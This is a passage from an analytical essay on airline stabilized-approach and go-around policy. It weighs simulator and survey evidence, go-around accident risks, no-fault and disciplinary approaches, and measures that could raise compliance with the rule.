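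Each approach was stable at 1,000 feet. On most runs, the simulator pushed the aircraft off course or off speed between 500 and 300 feet, for instance with a five-second burst of headwind. The pilots had the criteria on a laminated card. They were told to go around if the aircraft was outside the limits at 300 feet or if either pilot was uncomfortable, and otherwise they could land.

Crews went around on 416 of the 768 runs and landed on the other 352. More than half of the go-arounds (221) began above 300 feet, before the rule required one. Another 86 began at or below the gate even though the aircraft was within limits.

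That leaves 193 approaches that were outside the limits at the gate or when the crew began a go-around below it. Crews went around in 109 of these and landed in the other 84, a compliance rate of 56 percent. This is far above the usual 3 percent, but these pilots had just learned the rule, they were expecting trouble, and a go-around would delay nobody. Even under these conditions, moving the gate to 300 feet did not make crews comply every time.

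Most of the pilots who broke the rule didn't know it. After each landing, both pilots were asked whether the approach had met the criteria at 300 feet. When it had been outside the limits, pilots answered 73 times that it was stable and 17 times that it wasn't. The deviations were often tiny. In the 737, only two of the approaches that broke the speed limit did so by more than 5 knots, and turbulence alone can change the speed by a few knots.

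These 84 landings were about as good as the 268 from stable approaches. The median touchdown was 653 feet into the target zone, against 700 feet for the stable approaches, and the median sink rate was 4.4 feet per second, against 4.2. The deviations were too small to show much about landing from a badly unstable approach, but the results support the complaint that a hard limit flags some harmless approaches. Campbell and colleagues suggest allowing momentary deviations if the crew corrects them by 300 feet.

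Pilots' opinions of the lower gate were mixed. Ten of the 24 found the criteria unacceptable, and the group split 11 to 11 on whether they were better than their own airline's. Twelve would have changed the 300-foot height. Nine of them wanted a higher gate, one wanted 200 feet, and the other two gave either no figure or no usable alternative. If pilots ignored the existing rule mainly because its gates were too high, they would probably have liked the lower one more.

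Several pilots also wanted to require that the engines run above idle, so that thrust would be available quickly for a go-around. Campbell and colleagues added this requirement to their final criteria.

### Strict rules and guided discretion

An early trigger can be worth having even if most of the approaches it flags would have ended safely. A crew has about 34 seconds left before the runway threshold at 500 feet, and about 19 at 300 feet. People also act later than they mean to. In the second simulator experiment, pilots pressed a button to mark when they would have gone around, and many said afterwards that they had forgotten to press it in time.

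Suppose a crew begins its go-around 200 feet below the gate. With a gate at 500 feet, the crew acts at 300 feet, where the simulated aircraft were still easy to correct. With a gate at 300 feet, it acts at 100 feet, where the aircraft were no longer easy to correct. Part of the old 500-foot gate's value may be that it leaves room for this delay.

The 2017 proposal also asks pilots to predict, at 1,000 and 500 feet, whether they will be stable by the next gate. Pilots in the Presage survey made a similar judgment when they trusted their experience and landed. A crew whose aircraft is slowing too gradually can convince itself at each check that it will be stable by the next gate, and continue the approach.

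Blajev and Curtis would answer that pilots already make these judgments, but without guidance. Once a crew has decided to ignore the gate, it has no further rule for judging which approaches are acceptable. They cite Tony Kern, a pilot and author on human behavior, who wants organizations to have as few rules as possible and enforce them. They suggest a mostly strict policy with limited exceptions that the company defines in advance.

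Their example is a rule that the aircraft must touch down within seven seconds of crossing the threshold. On a short, contaminated runway with a tailwind, the crew would have no discretion. On a long, dry runway with a headwind, the crew could agree before the descent to allow 10 seconds, as long as the runway exceeded the required length by a set percentage. The three extra seconds would use about 750 feet of runway.

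This differs from Airbus's exception for small corrections, which the crew applies at the gate, when it is busy and already wants to land. A limit agreed before the descent is harder for the crew to loosen. But it can go out of date, as the recorded weather did at Roanoke, so the company would have to say which changes cancel the exception.

The evidence conflicts on whether pilots want limits that depend on the runway. Braking conditions mattered a lot in the Presage questionnaire, and 18 of the 24 pilots in the second simulator experiment wanted criteria that varied with the environment. But in the third experiment, pilots who had gone around almost never said a longer runway would have changed their decision, and none said better braking would have. They explained that they had decided much earlier in the flight whether the runway was acceptable.

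Pilots could also lose faith in the criteria because they have broken them, as Blajev and Curtis suspect. In the Presage survey, pilots who had only gone around in the past five years agreed with company policy more than the other groups did (4.78 out of 6, against 4.24 to 4.37). This could be because pilots who believe in the rule follow it, or because pilots who land from unstable approaches come to think less of it. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. An airline could test them by asking new pilots for their views before they start flying the line and comparing the answers with their later flight data.

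### Telling a bad threshold from bad compliance

If pilots ignore the rule because it applies to harmless approaches, compliance should rise steeply with the danger. Crews would nearly always go around when they were 40 knots over the limit approaching a short, wet runway, but seldom when they were 3 knots over approaching a long, dry one. If they landed about equally often in both cases, moving the threshold would do little good. Airlines could check this by using their flight data to compare compliance across deviations of different sizes and at different heights.

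Recorded flight data could also show whether the existing gates mark a real increase in risk. An analyst would take aircraft that were outside the limits at 500 feet but within them by 300, and compare their landings with those of aircraft that had been stable throughout. Accidents are too rare for this comparison, so the analyst would need a more common problem, such as failing to slow below 80 knots with 2,000 feet of runway remaining, as Blajev and Curtis's proposed landing guidelines call for. If the two groups missed that mark equally often, a mandatory go-around at 500 feet would be hard to justify for approaches that become stable by 300 feet. The comparison would have to match runways and weather, because crews are probably more willing to continue an unstable approach when conditions are good.

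The most direct test is for an airline to move the gate and see what crews do, but the compliance rate alone could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 aircraft are outside the limits at 500 feet. Crews go around in 30 of them, 700 are back within limits by 300 feet, and 270 land without having met them. Under a 300-foot gate, the same flights could give a compliance rate of 10 percent instead of 3, because the 700 recoveries would no longer count as violations. The airline should therefore also count landings from approaches still unstable at 300 feet. If that number stays at 270, the new gate has raised the compliance rate without changing how crews fly.

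## The risks and costs of the go-around itself

A gate that flags harmless approaches also leads to unnecessary go-arounds, which have their own dangers. A go-around usually begins close to the ground, and the crew has to reverse most of what it was doing a few seconds earlier. Blajev and Curtis write that the risk of losing control is higher in a go-around than in other phases of flight. They conclude that crews should go around only when landing would be riskier, but they could not say at what point that becomes true.

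### Why the maneuver is hard

A twin-engine airliner has to be able to climb away from an abandoned landing with one engine failed. With both engines running, it has far more thrust than it needs, and by the end of a flight it is also light because it has burned much of its fuel. Full thrust accelerates it sharply and pushes the nose up. In simulator sessions for BEA's *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), some Airbus A330s climbed at around 4,000 feet per minute. At that rate, an aircraft goes from 200 feet to 2,500 feet in about 35 seconds. (BEA, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses, is France's aviation accident investigator.)

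During a go-around, the crew has to set the nose angle, flaps and gear, check what the automatic systems are doing, and answer the controller, who may change the route. BEA found that the pilot monitoring has the heavier workload, which leaves little attention for checking the other pilot's flying. One captain told BEA about looking away for a few seconds at about 500 feet to change a radio frequency. When the captain looked back, the co-pilot had frozen, the nose was down and the aircraft was descending.

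In cloud or darkness, the acceleration can also feel like the nose rising, which is called a somatogravic illusion. According to the BEA, the angle a pilot feels can differ from the true one by up to 15 degrees. A pilot who trusts the feeling may push the nose down toward the ground.

Pilots get little practice at go-arounds. The 2013 go-around safety forum in Brussels estimated that a short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two to three years. BEA estimates once every 5 to 10 years for long-haul crews. The two long-haul estimates are probably based on different amounts of flying. At the long-haul go-around rate of 0.40 percent of approaches, a pilot would fly about 80 to 125 approaches a year under the forum's estimate and 25 to 50 under BEA's.

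BEA also surveyed 831 airline pilots, and 57 percent had flown fewer than five go-arounds at the controls in their careers. Only 12 percent said they had found it difficult to set and hold the nose angle, but 58 percent of the instructors said their trainees did. Trainees are less experienced, which may explain much of the gap, but some pilots may also be worse at this than they realize.

As FlightGlobal explained in 2014, training rules based on ideas from the 1950s had crews practicing go-arounds in simulators mostly with a failed engine. The aircraft then climbs more slowly than with every engine working, so the crew has more time. In BEA's survey, 85 percent of pilots felt sufficiently trained for a go-around with a failed engine, but almost half did not feel sufficiently trained for one with every engine working. In *What Goes Around*, an article about the study, Werfelman (2014) goes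 further and writes that most pilots lack adequate training for the latter. EASA (2014), the European regulator, cited BEA's recommendations in a bulletin on go-around training.

### How often go-arounds go wrong

Blajev and Curtis used data from almost 500,000 flights and more than 1,500 go-arounds, apparently the same data as in Airbus's survey. Fifteen percent of the go-arounds began below 200 feet, and 7 percent, or about 100, began below 50 feet, when the aircraft was almost on the runway.

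Crews exceeded the speed limit for the flaps in 2.4 percent of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4 percent in larger ones. This happened more often after unstable approaches and when the crew failed to reach or hold the right nose angle.

The Brussels forum found a much higher rate, with one in 10 go-around reports recording a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running too low on fuel. The summary of Blajev and Curtis's report gives this as one in 10 go-arounds, rather than one in 10 reports. Where reporting is voluntary, crews are probably more likely to report a go-around that went badly, so the true share of go-arounds with a hazardous outcome could be well below 10 percent. The flap data can't settle the true share because they wouldn't show a near miss with another aircraft.

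Blajev and Curtis also reviewed 64 go-arounds from published investigations of events between 2000 and 2012. They rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate risk and 21 as having no added risk. Each go-around had prompted an investigation, so the sample isn't random and doesn't show how often go-arounds are dangerous. It is more useful for comparing the dangerous go-arounds with the others.

| Recorded in the investigation | High risk | Moderate risk | No added risk |
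|---|---|---|---|
| Crew seriously broke procedures beforehand | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Late decision to go around | 39% | 8% | Over 8% |
| Complex situation at the time of the decision | 50% | 8% | About 8% |
| At least one pilot with little relevant experience | 73% | 64% | 60% |

The percentages for late decisions represent seven high-risk events and two moderate ones. Investigators probably also look harder for delays after a serious accident, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, it makes sense that a late go-around is more dangerous, because the crew has less height in which to recover from a mistake.

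In 34 of the 43 events with added risk, pilots mishandled or mismanaged the go-around. Failing to start it properly was twice as common as losing the correct path afterwards. Nine of the attempted go-arounds ended in fatal accidents. A particular warning sign in these accidents was that the crew had already violated the landing minimums, which set how low pilots may descend without seeing the runway.

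High-risk go-arounds were less likely than moderate-risk ones to follow an unstable approach, and more likely to surprise the crew. This is mildly encouraging for the stabilized approach rule, because a crew that goes around at the 500-foot gate still has some height and can discuss the possibility in advance. But the flap data suggest that an unstable approach makes the go-around harder to fly, perhaps because the aircraft is often already too fast. The safest go-around is probably one that the crew expects and begins early from a stable approach, but the rule requires go-arounds only from unstable approaches.

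### The French study

BEA began its study after three fatal accidents in 2009 and 2010. It searched its own records and an ICAO database of 20,490 occurrences for cases in which a crew lost control of the flight path during a go-around or a similar attempt to climb. It found at least 25 accidents and serious incidents from 1985 to 2010. BEA counts 15 fatal accidents of this type in that period, which killed 954 people and accounted for 3.7 percent of all deaths in public air transport. In 2009 and 2010 the share was 22 percent. The true totals may be higher, because at least two known incidents were missing from ICAO's database.

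In a typical case, something unexpected happens as the crew applies full thrust, such as a controller assigning a new altitude. The aircraft climbs at first, then gradually begins to descend, and neither pilot clearly reacts. It hits the ground, or nearly does, less than a minute after the go-around began.

BEA recreated some of these conditions with 11 crews in Boeing 777 and Airbus A330 simulators, without telling them to expect a go-around. When the crews had descended below 200 feet, a controller told them to go around because of traffic on the runway. The published procedure was to climb straight ahead to 5,000 feet, but the controller told them to turn slightly left and stop climbing at 2,500 feet.

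None of the crews followed the go-around procedure exactly. Three of the six Airbus crews climbed at least 500 feet too high, one of them by 1,400 feet. The Boeing crews overshot by at most 140 feet. BEA thinks limiting thrust helps prevent this, because the 777 normally restricts its climb to 2,000 feet per minute in a go-around. Airbus had introduced a reduced-thrust setting on the A380 and was having it certified for the A330 and A340. BEA deliberately made the scenario awkward, so the results show how these errors develop but not how often they happen on ordinary flights.

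### Flydubai Flight 981

A Boeing 737-800 flying from Dubai crashed at Rostov-on-Don, Russia, on March 19, 2016, killing all 62 people on board, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's official investigation page, *Boeing 737-800 А6-FDN 19.03.2016*. On the first approach, the crew received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, at about 1,115 feet. 50SkyShades' *Russian interim report details last moments of flydubai Boeing 737 crash* reports that they went around, then circled while waiting for better weather. They left the holding pattern an hour and 46 minutes after the warning.

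The crew also went around from the second approach. According to the investigators' findings, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft's tendency to pitch up was so strong this time that the captain had to push on the control column with up to 50 pounds of force. The captain also used the trim switches, which tilt the horizontal tail surface and can relieve the force on the column. FlightGlobal's *Flydubai crash stabiliser shift commanded from yoke* reports that someone held the switches for 12 seconds, and the tail surface moved 5 degrees in the nose-down direction. The aircraft dived from about 2,950 feet and hit the runway.

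The investigators attributed the 12 seconds to the captain's insufficient knowledge and skill with manual trim, and thought a somatogravic illusion might have contributed. They concluded that he had become completely disoriented. AVweb's *FlyDubai Jet Crashed Nose-Down During Go-Around* reports that the committee had already used its interim report to support BEA's call for more go-around training and more realistic simulators.

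The accident doesn't show that the crew should have landed, because the aircraft's speed was changing suddenly on final approach and landing might have been just as dangerous. Diverting before the second attempt would have avoided both risks, and other flights had already diverted. The Fiji Times reported in *Report cites pilot error in 2016 Flydubai plane crash in Russia* that the pilots discussed diverting, but were concerned about exceeding their duty hours on the return flight and about the airline's recommendation to give priority to landing. Flydubai said its control center had recommended trying to land but left the decision to the captain.

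### Fuel, delay and other traffic

After a go-around, the crew has to fly another approach or divert. In the flight data, the go-around rate was 0.20 percent at airlines whose crews seemed more likely to divert and 0.35 percent at airlines whose crews seemed less likely to. Pilots may go around less often when doing so is more expensive, as participants did when Causse and colleagues attached money to the decision. The two groups may also differ in their routes and weather, which could explain some of the difference.

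The fuel and time for another approach depend on the aircraft, the airport and the traffic. If it took 15 minutes, for example, and every crew followed the rule, the 38,800 extra go-arounds per million approaches would add 9,700 hours of flying. That averages only about 35 seconds per flight across the industry, but each crew that goes around has to fly the full 15 minutes and burn the fuel for it.

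Full compliance would also give controllers more work. At the usual rate, a runway with 30 landings an hour has a go-around about every 11 hours. With full compliance it would have more than one an hour, and controllers would have to give each aircraft a safe route away from other traffic and a second place in the landing sequence.

Controllers often let an aircraft take off between two landings, so an unexpected go-around can put two climbing aircraft close together. In the 64-event review, Blajev and Curtis attributed the risk in eight cases to controllers. In five of these, controllers misjudged takeoffs near an unexpected go-around. The aircraft came too close together in four of the five, and in the other the danger was another aircraft's wake turbulence.

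### When going around is safer

In 2014, William Bozin, then the Foundation's acting chief operating officer, said that a small deviation from the criteria doesn't necessarily create enough risk to justify a go-around. FlightGlobal, which reported his remarks, asked whether landing from an unstable approach might be less dangerous than going around.

To answer that for a particular approach, an analyst would have to estimate the chance of an accident if the crew continues and the chance if it goes around, given the aircraft's height, speed and surroundings. The first estimate has to include the chance that the crew continues and then goes around from 50 feet. The second has to include the risk of the next approach and landing. The analyst would also have to weight each chance by how bad the accident would be. Blajev and Curtis write that go-around accidents are less common than approach-and-landing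 accidents but kill more people per accident.

The one-in-10 figure for hazardous outcomes doesn't measure the risk of an accident. If one in 5,000 hazardous go-arounds ended in an accident, the risk would be 1 in 50,000 go-arounds, and if one in 500 did, it would be 1 in 5,000. The figure also counts exceeded limits, and every unstable approach exceeds a limit by definition, so a fair comparison would use events of similar severity on both sides, such as near loss of control in a go-around and a near overrun after landing.

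We can roughly estimate the accident risk from BEA's list, which includes nine fatal accidents from 2000 to 2010. If we assume 25 million flights a year and the usual go-around rate, crews made about 800,000 go-arounds in those 11 years, or roughly 90,000 for each fatal accident. This risk is broadly similar to the earlier illustrative figures for landing from an unstable approach, 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 216,000.

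These numbers can't show which choice is safer. The landing figures are for accidents of all kinds in 2025, while the go-around estimate covers only fatal accidents of one type in an earlier period. The estimate also includes go-arounds in terrible weather, when landing might have been worse. But it is still a good reason not to treat the risk of a go-around as negligible.

Average risks also hide differences between unstable approaches. Suppose the 40,000 unstable approaches per million flights would cause 0.8 accidents if every crew landed, and the most dangerous tenth account for 90 percent of that risk. The table shows what would happen if crews went around instead, for two go-around risks, one close to the rough estimate and one 10 times lower. It assumes each go-around eliminates the landing risk.

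| Unstable approaches | Number | Landing accidents avoided | Go-around accidents added at 1 in 90,000 | Go-around accidents added at 1 in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous tenth | 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| All others | 36,000 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Going around from the most dangerous tenth of unstable approaches is clearly worthwhile at either go-around risk. For the other nine-tenths, going around causes five times as many accidents as it prevents at the higher risk, but prevents twice as many as it causes at the lower risk. The break-even point for these approaches is a go-around risk of 1 in 450,000. Strict compliance across all unstable approaches would still reduce accidents overall at either risk, but at the higher risk, a rule that picked out the dangerous approaches would achieve nearly twice the net reduction.

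The risk of a go-around might also change if crews followed the rule. Pilots who went around 14 times as often would be better practiced and less surprised, which should make each go-around safer. But more go-arounds would also cause more conflicts with other traffic. A comparison based on today's rare go-arounds could therefore overstate or understate the risk of going around if crews complied.

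The 2017 report listed this comparison as future work and said the Foundation should ensure that its industry partners pursued it. Later FAA and NASA simulator experiments supplied part of the comparison by measuring how well pilots landed after unstable approaches, but they didn't estimate the accident risk of the go-arounds that a stricter gate would require. BEA's study examined go-arounds without estimating what would have happened if those crews had landed.

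## What no-fault protection covers and how airlines manage the rule

A no-fault policy removes only one deterrent to going around, punishment by the airline. It can't make the go-around quicker or safer, and pilots still face the delay, the extra fuel, the explanation to passengers and the effect on the crew's duty hours.

Pilots in the Presage survey said these drawbacks mattered little. Blajev and Curtis report that personal resistance to the demands of a go-around scored 1.63 on the four-point scale of influence among pilots assigned to recall a landing, and 1.44 among those assigned to recall a go-around. Fuel scored 1.38 and 1.25, and the difference was not significant. Pilots may not notice that inconvenience influences them, or may not like to admit it, so the true influence could be larger.

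The no-fault promise is also narrower than it sounds. It binds only the airline, so a regulator can still ask for an explanation. It covers the go-around but not necessarily the mistakes that made the approach unstable, and it doesn't specify what happens to a crew that lands when it should have gone around.

That last gap matters because everyone on board and in the control tower notices a go-around, while an unstable landing may show up only in the flight data, if the software reports it. A crew can therefore expect questions, however friendly, after a go-around but usually none after an unstable landing.

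### Hard landings at Air India Express

Rules on other subjects can make this imbalance worse. *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV* (Gokhale, 2010) examined how the airline treated hard landings and go-arounds before the Mangalore crash. Gokhale, a retired air marshal, led the official court of inquiry.

The airline's flight safety department called pilots in for counselling if they touched down at more than 1.65 g (a vertical acceleration of 1.65 times gravity). Boeing's maintenance manual gave a figure of 2.1 g, to be read together with other measurements. The inquiry also heard that an official of India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had verbally told the airline to report landings of 1.8 g or more.

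A pilot who wants a gentle touchdown tends to hold the aircraft off the runway a little longer, so a strict limit on hard landings can encourage long landings. A go-around at this airline also led to an incident report, so a pilot who arrived high and fast had reason to avoid both going around and landing firmly.

Pilots told the inquiry that they dreaded counselling. They thought a bad remark could damage their careers, and some sessions appeared on crew schedules that their colleagues could read. None of them gave a specific example of harsh treatment, although the inquiry had received informal accounts of it. Some pilots also said that trying to stay within the landing limits could be stressful. This is evidence of how pilots felt, but Gokhale gives no data on whether their landings became longer.

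The captain of Flight 812 had been through one of these sessions. He joined the airline in December 2008, according to AeroSafety World. A year later, he commanded a flight that touched down at 1.9 g, with the first officer flying. The department called him in on March 17, 2010, about two months before the crash. The head of flight safety described the session as friendly, but colleagues said the captain was upset. Some thought he resented being called in for a first incident that was within Boeing's figure.

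The inquiry concluded that neither the counselling nor the incident report for a go-around contributed to the accident. Gokhale argues that a highly experienced captain would not have let the prospect of a report influence him. Even if he had stopped on the runway, the flight data would have revealed his violations and led to another reprimand. And no prudent pilot arriving that high and fast would try for a smooth touchdown.

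The argument about the flight data is the weakest of these. It depends on the captain having thought ahead to what the airline would find, but the inquiry also concluded that he had probably not fully recovered from a long sleep and that his judgment may have been impaired. The airline was also slow to analyze its flight data, taking about three weeks, and it checked cockpit voice recordings only from flights into Mumbai.

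The evidence better supports the view that the captain wasn't trying to land softly. The aircraft was so fast that a protective system partly retracted the flaps, then extended them again during the flare as it slowed. Gokhale blames this flap movement for the long float. The recorder showed 1.5 g when both main wheels were on the ground, below the airline's limit, but a soft touchdown doesn't show what the pilot intended. The inquiry was probably right not to blame the counselling, though it couldn't rule out some influence on the captain.

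### What the inquiry asked India's regulator to change

Although Gokhale rejected both policies as causes, he recommended changing them. He asked the DGCA to publish limits within which a hard landing or a go-around would lead to neither an incident report nor punishment, and to stop its officials from setting such limits verbally. For go-arounds, this would go further than the usual no-fault promise, because it would remove the report as well as the penalty.

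He told the airline to make counselling participative and "non-punitive, unless absolutely necessary". He said managers should still state errors clearly, but discreetly, and should praise pilots for good decisions. He thought a personal session was usually appropriate only for a persistent trend, and that an email could sometimes replace it.

No-fault policies don't address whether a first officer can start a go-around. The inquiry listed ambiguous instructions on this as a contributing factor, and the ambiguity probably explained why the first officer repeatedly called for a go-around but never took the controls. Gokhale also recommended that the DGCA set a standard procedure for first officers whose captains don't go around in time.

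A promise not to punish go-arounds does little to help a first officer here. Taking the controls from a captain close to the ground is a much bigger step than going around, and a first officer might reasonably expect trouble for it even at an airline with a no-fault policy. This first officer died before management had dealt with his written complaint about another captain.

In 2020, another Air India Express flight crashed at Kozhikode, killing 21 people. According to NDTV, investigators wrote that the first officer knew the approach was unstable and that the captain was not responding. By then, the airline's written procedures addressed the point Gokhale had found ambiguous and required the first officer to take over and go around, but he didn't. The investigators also blamed a "faulty" personnel policy and said that similar accidents at the airline pointed to deeper failures.

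### What managers know about compliance

Airline managers decide whether anyone follows up after an unstable landing. The Flight Safety Foundation's 1998 task force identified company management failure as a circumstantial factor in 46 percent of the 76 cases it studied in detail. The Foundation's *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a regional safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes management as "generally disengaged" from noncompliance.

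That description rests largely on a second Presage survey, of managers. The Foundation, two airline trade associations and several airlines sent out the invitations. The survey site received 880 visits, but only 164 people (19 percent) completed the questionnaire, compared with 34 percent for the longer pilot survey. Blajev and Curtis take the low response as a sign of disengagement. It might also mean that busy managers ignore surveys, or that many visitors found the questions weren't meant for them.

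Presage had planned to include only people with authority to recommend or change go-around policy, but just 103 of the 164 qualified. It added 25 who were responsible for the quality of daily operations and found no systematic differences between the two groups' answers. The combined sample of 128 was not very senior. Only 2 percent were directors or above, nearly a third were instructors, check pilots or other pilots, and fewer than half could change policy themselves.

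| Compliance rate the manager was asked about | Managers giving an estimate | Average estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 34 | 20% | 1–80% |
| Own company | 54 | 34% | 0–100% |
| Own company, according to its flight data | 54 | 44% | 0–100% |

About 20 of the 34 managers who estimated the industry rate put it below 10 percent, which is reasonably close to the usual figure of 3 percent. A minority of very high guesses pulled the average up, which makes managers look far too optimistic about the industry rate when most were not. More strikingly, 94 of the 128 managers gave no estimate.

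Estimates for managers' own companies are harder to interpret. Blajev and Curtis treat any flight-data rate of 10 percent or more as probably wrong, because the industry average is so much lower. Many managers who reported such rates probably were wrong. But some may have worked for unusually compliant airlines, as Blajev and Curtis acknowledge, and others may have used software that counted only the worst approaches. A few may have confused compliance with the share of approaches that were stable, which would normally be above 95 percent.

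Whatever the true rates were, managers generally felt little urgency to act on them. On a six-point agreement scale, their answers averaged 4.42 for the effectiveness of their go-around procedures and 4.12 for satisfaction with compliance. The statement "I feel a sense of urgency to act on our company's go-around rates" averaged only 3.06. The 14 managers who reported go-around rates below 10 percent from flight data felt more urgency (4.36) than the 40 who reported higher rates (3.18). Knowing that the rate is low may make managers worry, but a group of 14 is too small to establish that.

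Thirty-seven percent of the managers disagreed with the statement that they debrief every crew that breaks the go-around policy. The statement began "I debrief", so some may have disagreed because a colleague does it. Even so, the result suggests that many crews hear nothing after landing from an unstable approach, as the pilots' accounts also indicated.

### The managers who saw the most risk

Presage also sorted the managers statistically into two groups by how similar their opinions were. About a third (45 people) saw high risk in their company's go-around compliance, and the other 83 saw less. The managers who saw high risk were more likely to say they could only recommend changes. They also felt less supported by their superiors (4.56 out of 6, against 5.35 for the other group) and less comfortable raising the subject with senior management.

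Blajev and Curtis suggest that the people who understand the problem best may have little power to fix it. If so, an airline could have a no-fault policy that nobody manages, even though some of its staff know the true compliance rate. But Blajev and Curtis give no figures for the difference in authority, and people who can't change a policy may simply be freer to criticize it.

The groups' differing opinions are weaker evidence than they look, because Presage formed the groups from those same opinions. The worried managers' greater sense of urgency, for example, partly results from how Presage sorted them. The managers' roles and estimated compliance rates are more informative, since Presage didn't use those in the sorting.

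The worried managers were less likely to say they debriefed every noncompliant crew, scoring 3.16 against the other managers' 4.19. They may have been more candid, or had less authority to call crews in. Or the other managers may have worried less because their airlines did follow up and so had fewer unstable landings.

Presage assumed that compliance was a serious problem at every airline and gave higher awareness scores to managers who agreed. A manager who was satisfied with compliance would have scored as unaware, even at an airline where compliance was excellent.

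Blajev and Curtis think managers who completed the survey were probably more engaged than those who didn't, so managers across the industry may be less aware than those in the sample. That is plausible, but nobody knows how the missing managers would have answered. Several respondents may also have worked for the same airline. The survey is good evidence that some managers responsible for the rule don't know how often crews follow it, but it doesn't show what share of the world's airlines have this problem.

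### Whether to penalize an unstable landing

If crews are questioned for going around but not for landing, an airline could try to correct the imbalance by penalizing landings from unstable approaches. Whether this would work depends on why crews continue those approaches. AIN's *The Psychology of an Unstable Approach* (2019), a column by the pilot and safety consultant Stuart Lau, gives two explanations. Academics emphasize psychological forces that a crew may be unable to overcome, while people with a practical outlook see "a fine line between complacency and complicity". Lau thinks both have some truth.

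A penalty can't deter a crew that doesn't know its approach is unstable, but it is more likely to influence pilots who knowingly break the rule and think nobody will mind. Blajev and Curtis argue that airlines' incentives encourage unstable landings, or at least don't discourage them. A rule that managers never enforce soon looks optional, and a pilot who goes around may resent colleagues who land on time from unstable approaches without consequences.

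In the pilot survey, expecting a reprimand for landing made no clear difference to what pilots did, which gives little support for relying on fear. But the survey didn't measure how likely or severe pilots thought a reprimand would be, so it doesn't show that discipline would fail.

Opponents of discipline worry that it will stop pilots from reporting honestly. Flight data would still show many unstable landings, but the airline would lose the crews' explanations. In the Presage survey, 35 to 44 percent of pilots, depending on the group, said a late clearance or poor directions from air traffic control had affected the approach. An airline that only punished the crew might never find out that one airport's controllers kept bringing aircraft in too high.

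Punishment could also discourage pilots from speaking up during the approach. When the monitoring pilot calls "not stabilized," the call creates a record that the crew knew about the problem. If that record can be used against both pilots, the monitoring pilot has more reason to stay quiet when the flying pilot needs the warning.

The number of cases is another obstacle to disciplining pilots. At the usual rates, an airline with 500 flights a day has about 19 unstable landings daily. If it punished every one, it would soon have to punish almost all of its pilots, unless the threat changed their behavior very quickly. Even at IATA's lower rate of unstable approaches, it would have five to seven cases a day.

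### Following up without punishment

For the Foundation's project, Blajev and Curtis proposed that management investigate every approach that continues to an unstable landing and follow up "non-punitively". Airlines would also set compliance targets, and regulators and industry auditors would check how airlines manage compliance. According to their slides, one airline raised awareness of noncompliance, set targets and investigated all unstable approaches that crews continued from June 2013 to May 2015.

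| | Usual no-fault policy | Gokhale's proposal to the DGCA | Foundation's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event covered | Go-around | Go-around or hard landing within published limits | Landing from an unstable approach |
| Punishment | None from the airline | None | None |
| Report or follow-up | Possible | No incident report | Investigation of every case |

The Foundation's proposal fills a gap in the usual policy. A crew that lands from an unstable approach can expect a conversation about it, from which the airline can learn why it happened. The conversation makes landing less convenient, even if it threatens no one's job.

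Managing compliance requires airlines to use flight data in a way that pilots may resist. Agreements with pilots' unions often restrict who can connect a recorded flight to a named crew. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend that management and pilots' associations agree, where necessary, on how to use the data to manage compliance. Otherwise, an airline may know its compliance rate but be unable to ask a crew what happened.

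Managers at Air India Express described counselling as friendly, but pilots still regarded it as a threat to their careers. Calling a conversation non-punitive is unlikely to reassure a pilot whose colleagues can see the appointment on the schedule. Pilots would also need to know who keeps a record of the conversation and whether that record can affect promotion or contract renewal.

Gokhale and the Foundation also disagree about when to follow up. Gokhale would reserve personal sessions mostly for repeated errors, while the Foundation wants management to look into every unstable landing. An airline could combine these approaches, and with 19 cases a day it would probably have to. It could send the crew a short request for information after each unstable landing and meet with them in person when a landing was especially dangerous or a pattern emerged.

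Gokhale's phrase "unless absolutely necessary" allows for punishment, but it leaves unclear when an airline should punish a pilot who keeps landing from unstable approaches after several friendly conversations. If the airline doesn't settle this, its pilots have reason to fear that any conversation could lead to discipline. It would do better to write down in advance which conduct isn't protected, such as deliberately landing after the other pilot has called for a go-around.

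## Measures that raise compliance

An airline can reduce unstable landings by preventing unstable approaches or by getting crews to go around from a larger share of them. Only the second raises the compliance rate, but Blajev and Curtis found that industry discussions of go-arounds often shifted to preventing unstable approaches. The table shows how each would change the outcomes of 1,000 approaches at the usual rates.

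| | Unstable approaches | Go-arounds from them | Unstable landings | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 40 | 1.2 | 38.8 | 3% |
| Half as many unstable approaches | 20 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 3% |
| Twice the compliance | 40 | 2.4 | 37.6 | 6% |
| Unstable landings halved by go-arounds alone | 40 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 51.5% |

Halving the number of unstable approaches prevents as many unstable landings as raising compliance from 3 percent to just over 50 percent and requires no extra go-arounds, so an airline has good reason to try it first. But it won't make crews more likely to go around when an approach is unstable, so a drop in unstable landings doesn't show that they have started following the rule.

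Some research on unstable approaches is mainly useful for preventing them. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* draws on 195 safety reports from one airline. Performance varied most in controlling speed, configuring the aircraft, talking to air traffic control and managing the flight path. Better briefings and monitoring could make all of these more reliable without changing what a crew does when an approach is still unstable at the gate.

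The American record suggests that compliance is harder to change. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, says the rate of go-arounds from unstable approaches has historically been low and has risen only marginally in recent years.

### Active callouts

Callouts are meant to help when a pilot hasn't noticed a deviation, or has noticed it but said nothing. The Canadian airline Porter used to have a silent check at 500 feet. Its director of flight operations, John Gronlund, explains in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that the only call the pilot monitoring could make at that height was "go around".

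A first officer who saw that the speed was 22 knots too high had to either tell the captain to abandon the landing or keep quiet. An active callout is an easier first step, because the first officer has to say something at the gate anyway, and "speed" is easier to say to a captain than "go around". Silence from the pilot monitoring is also a warning, because it could mean that pilot is incapacitated.

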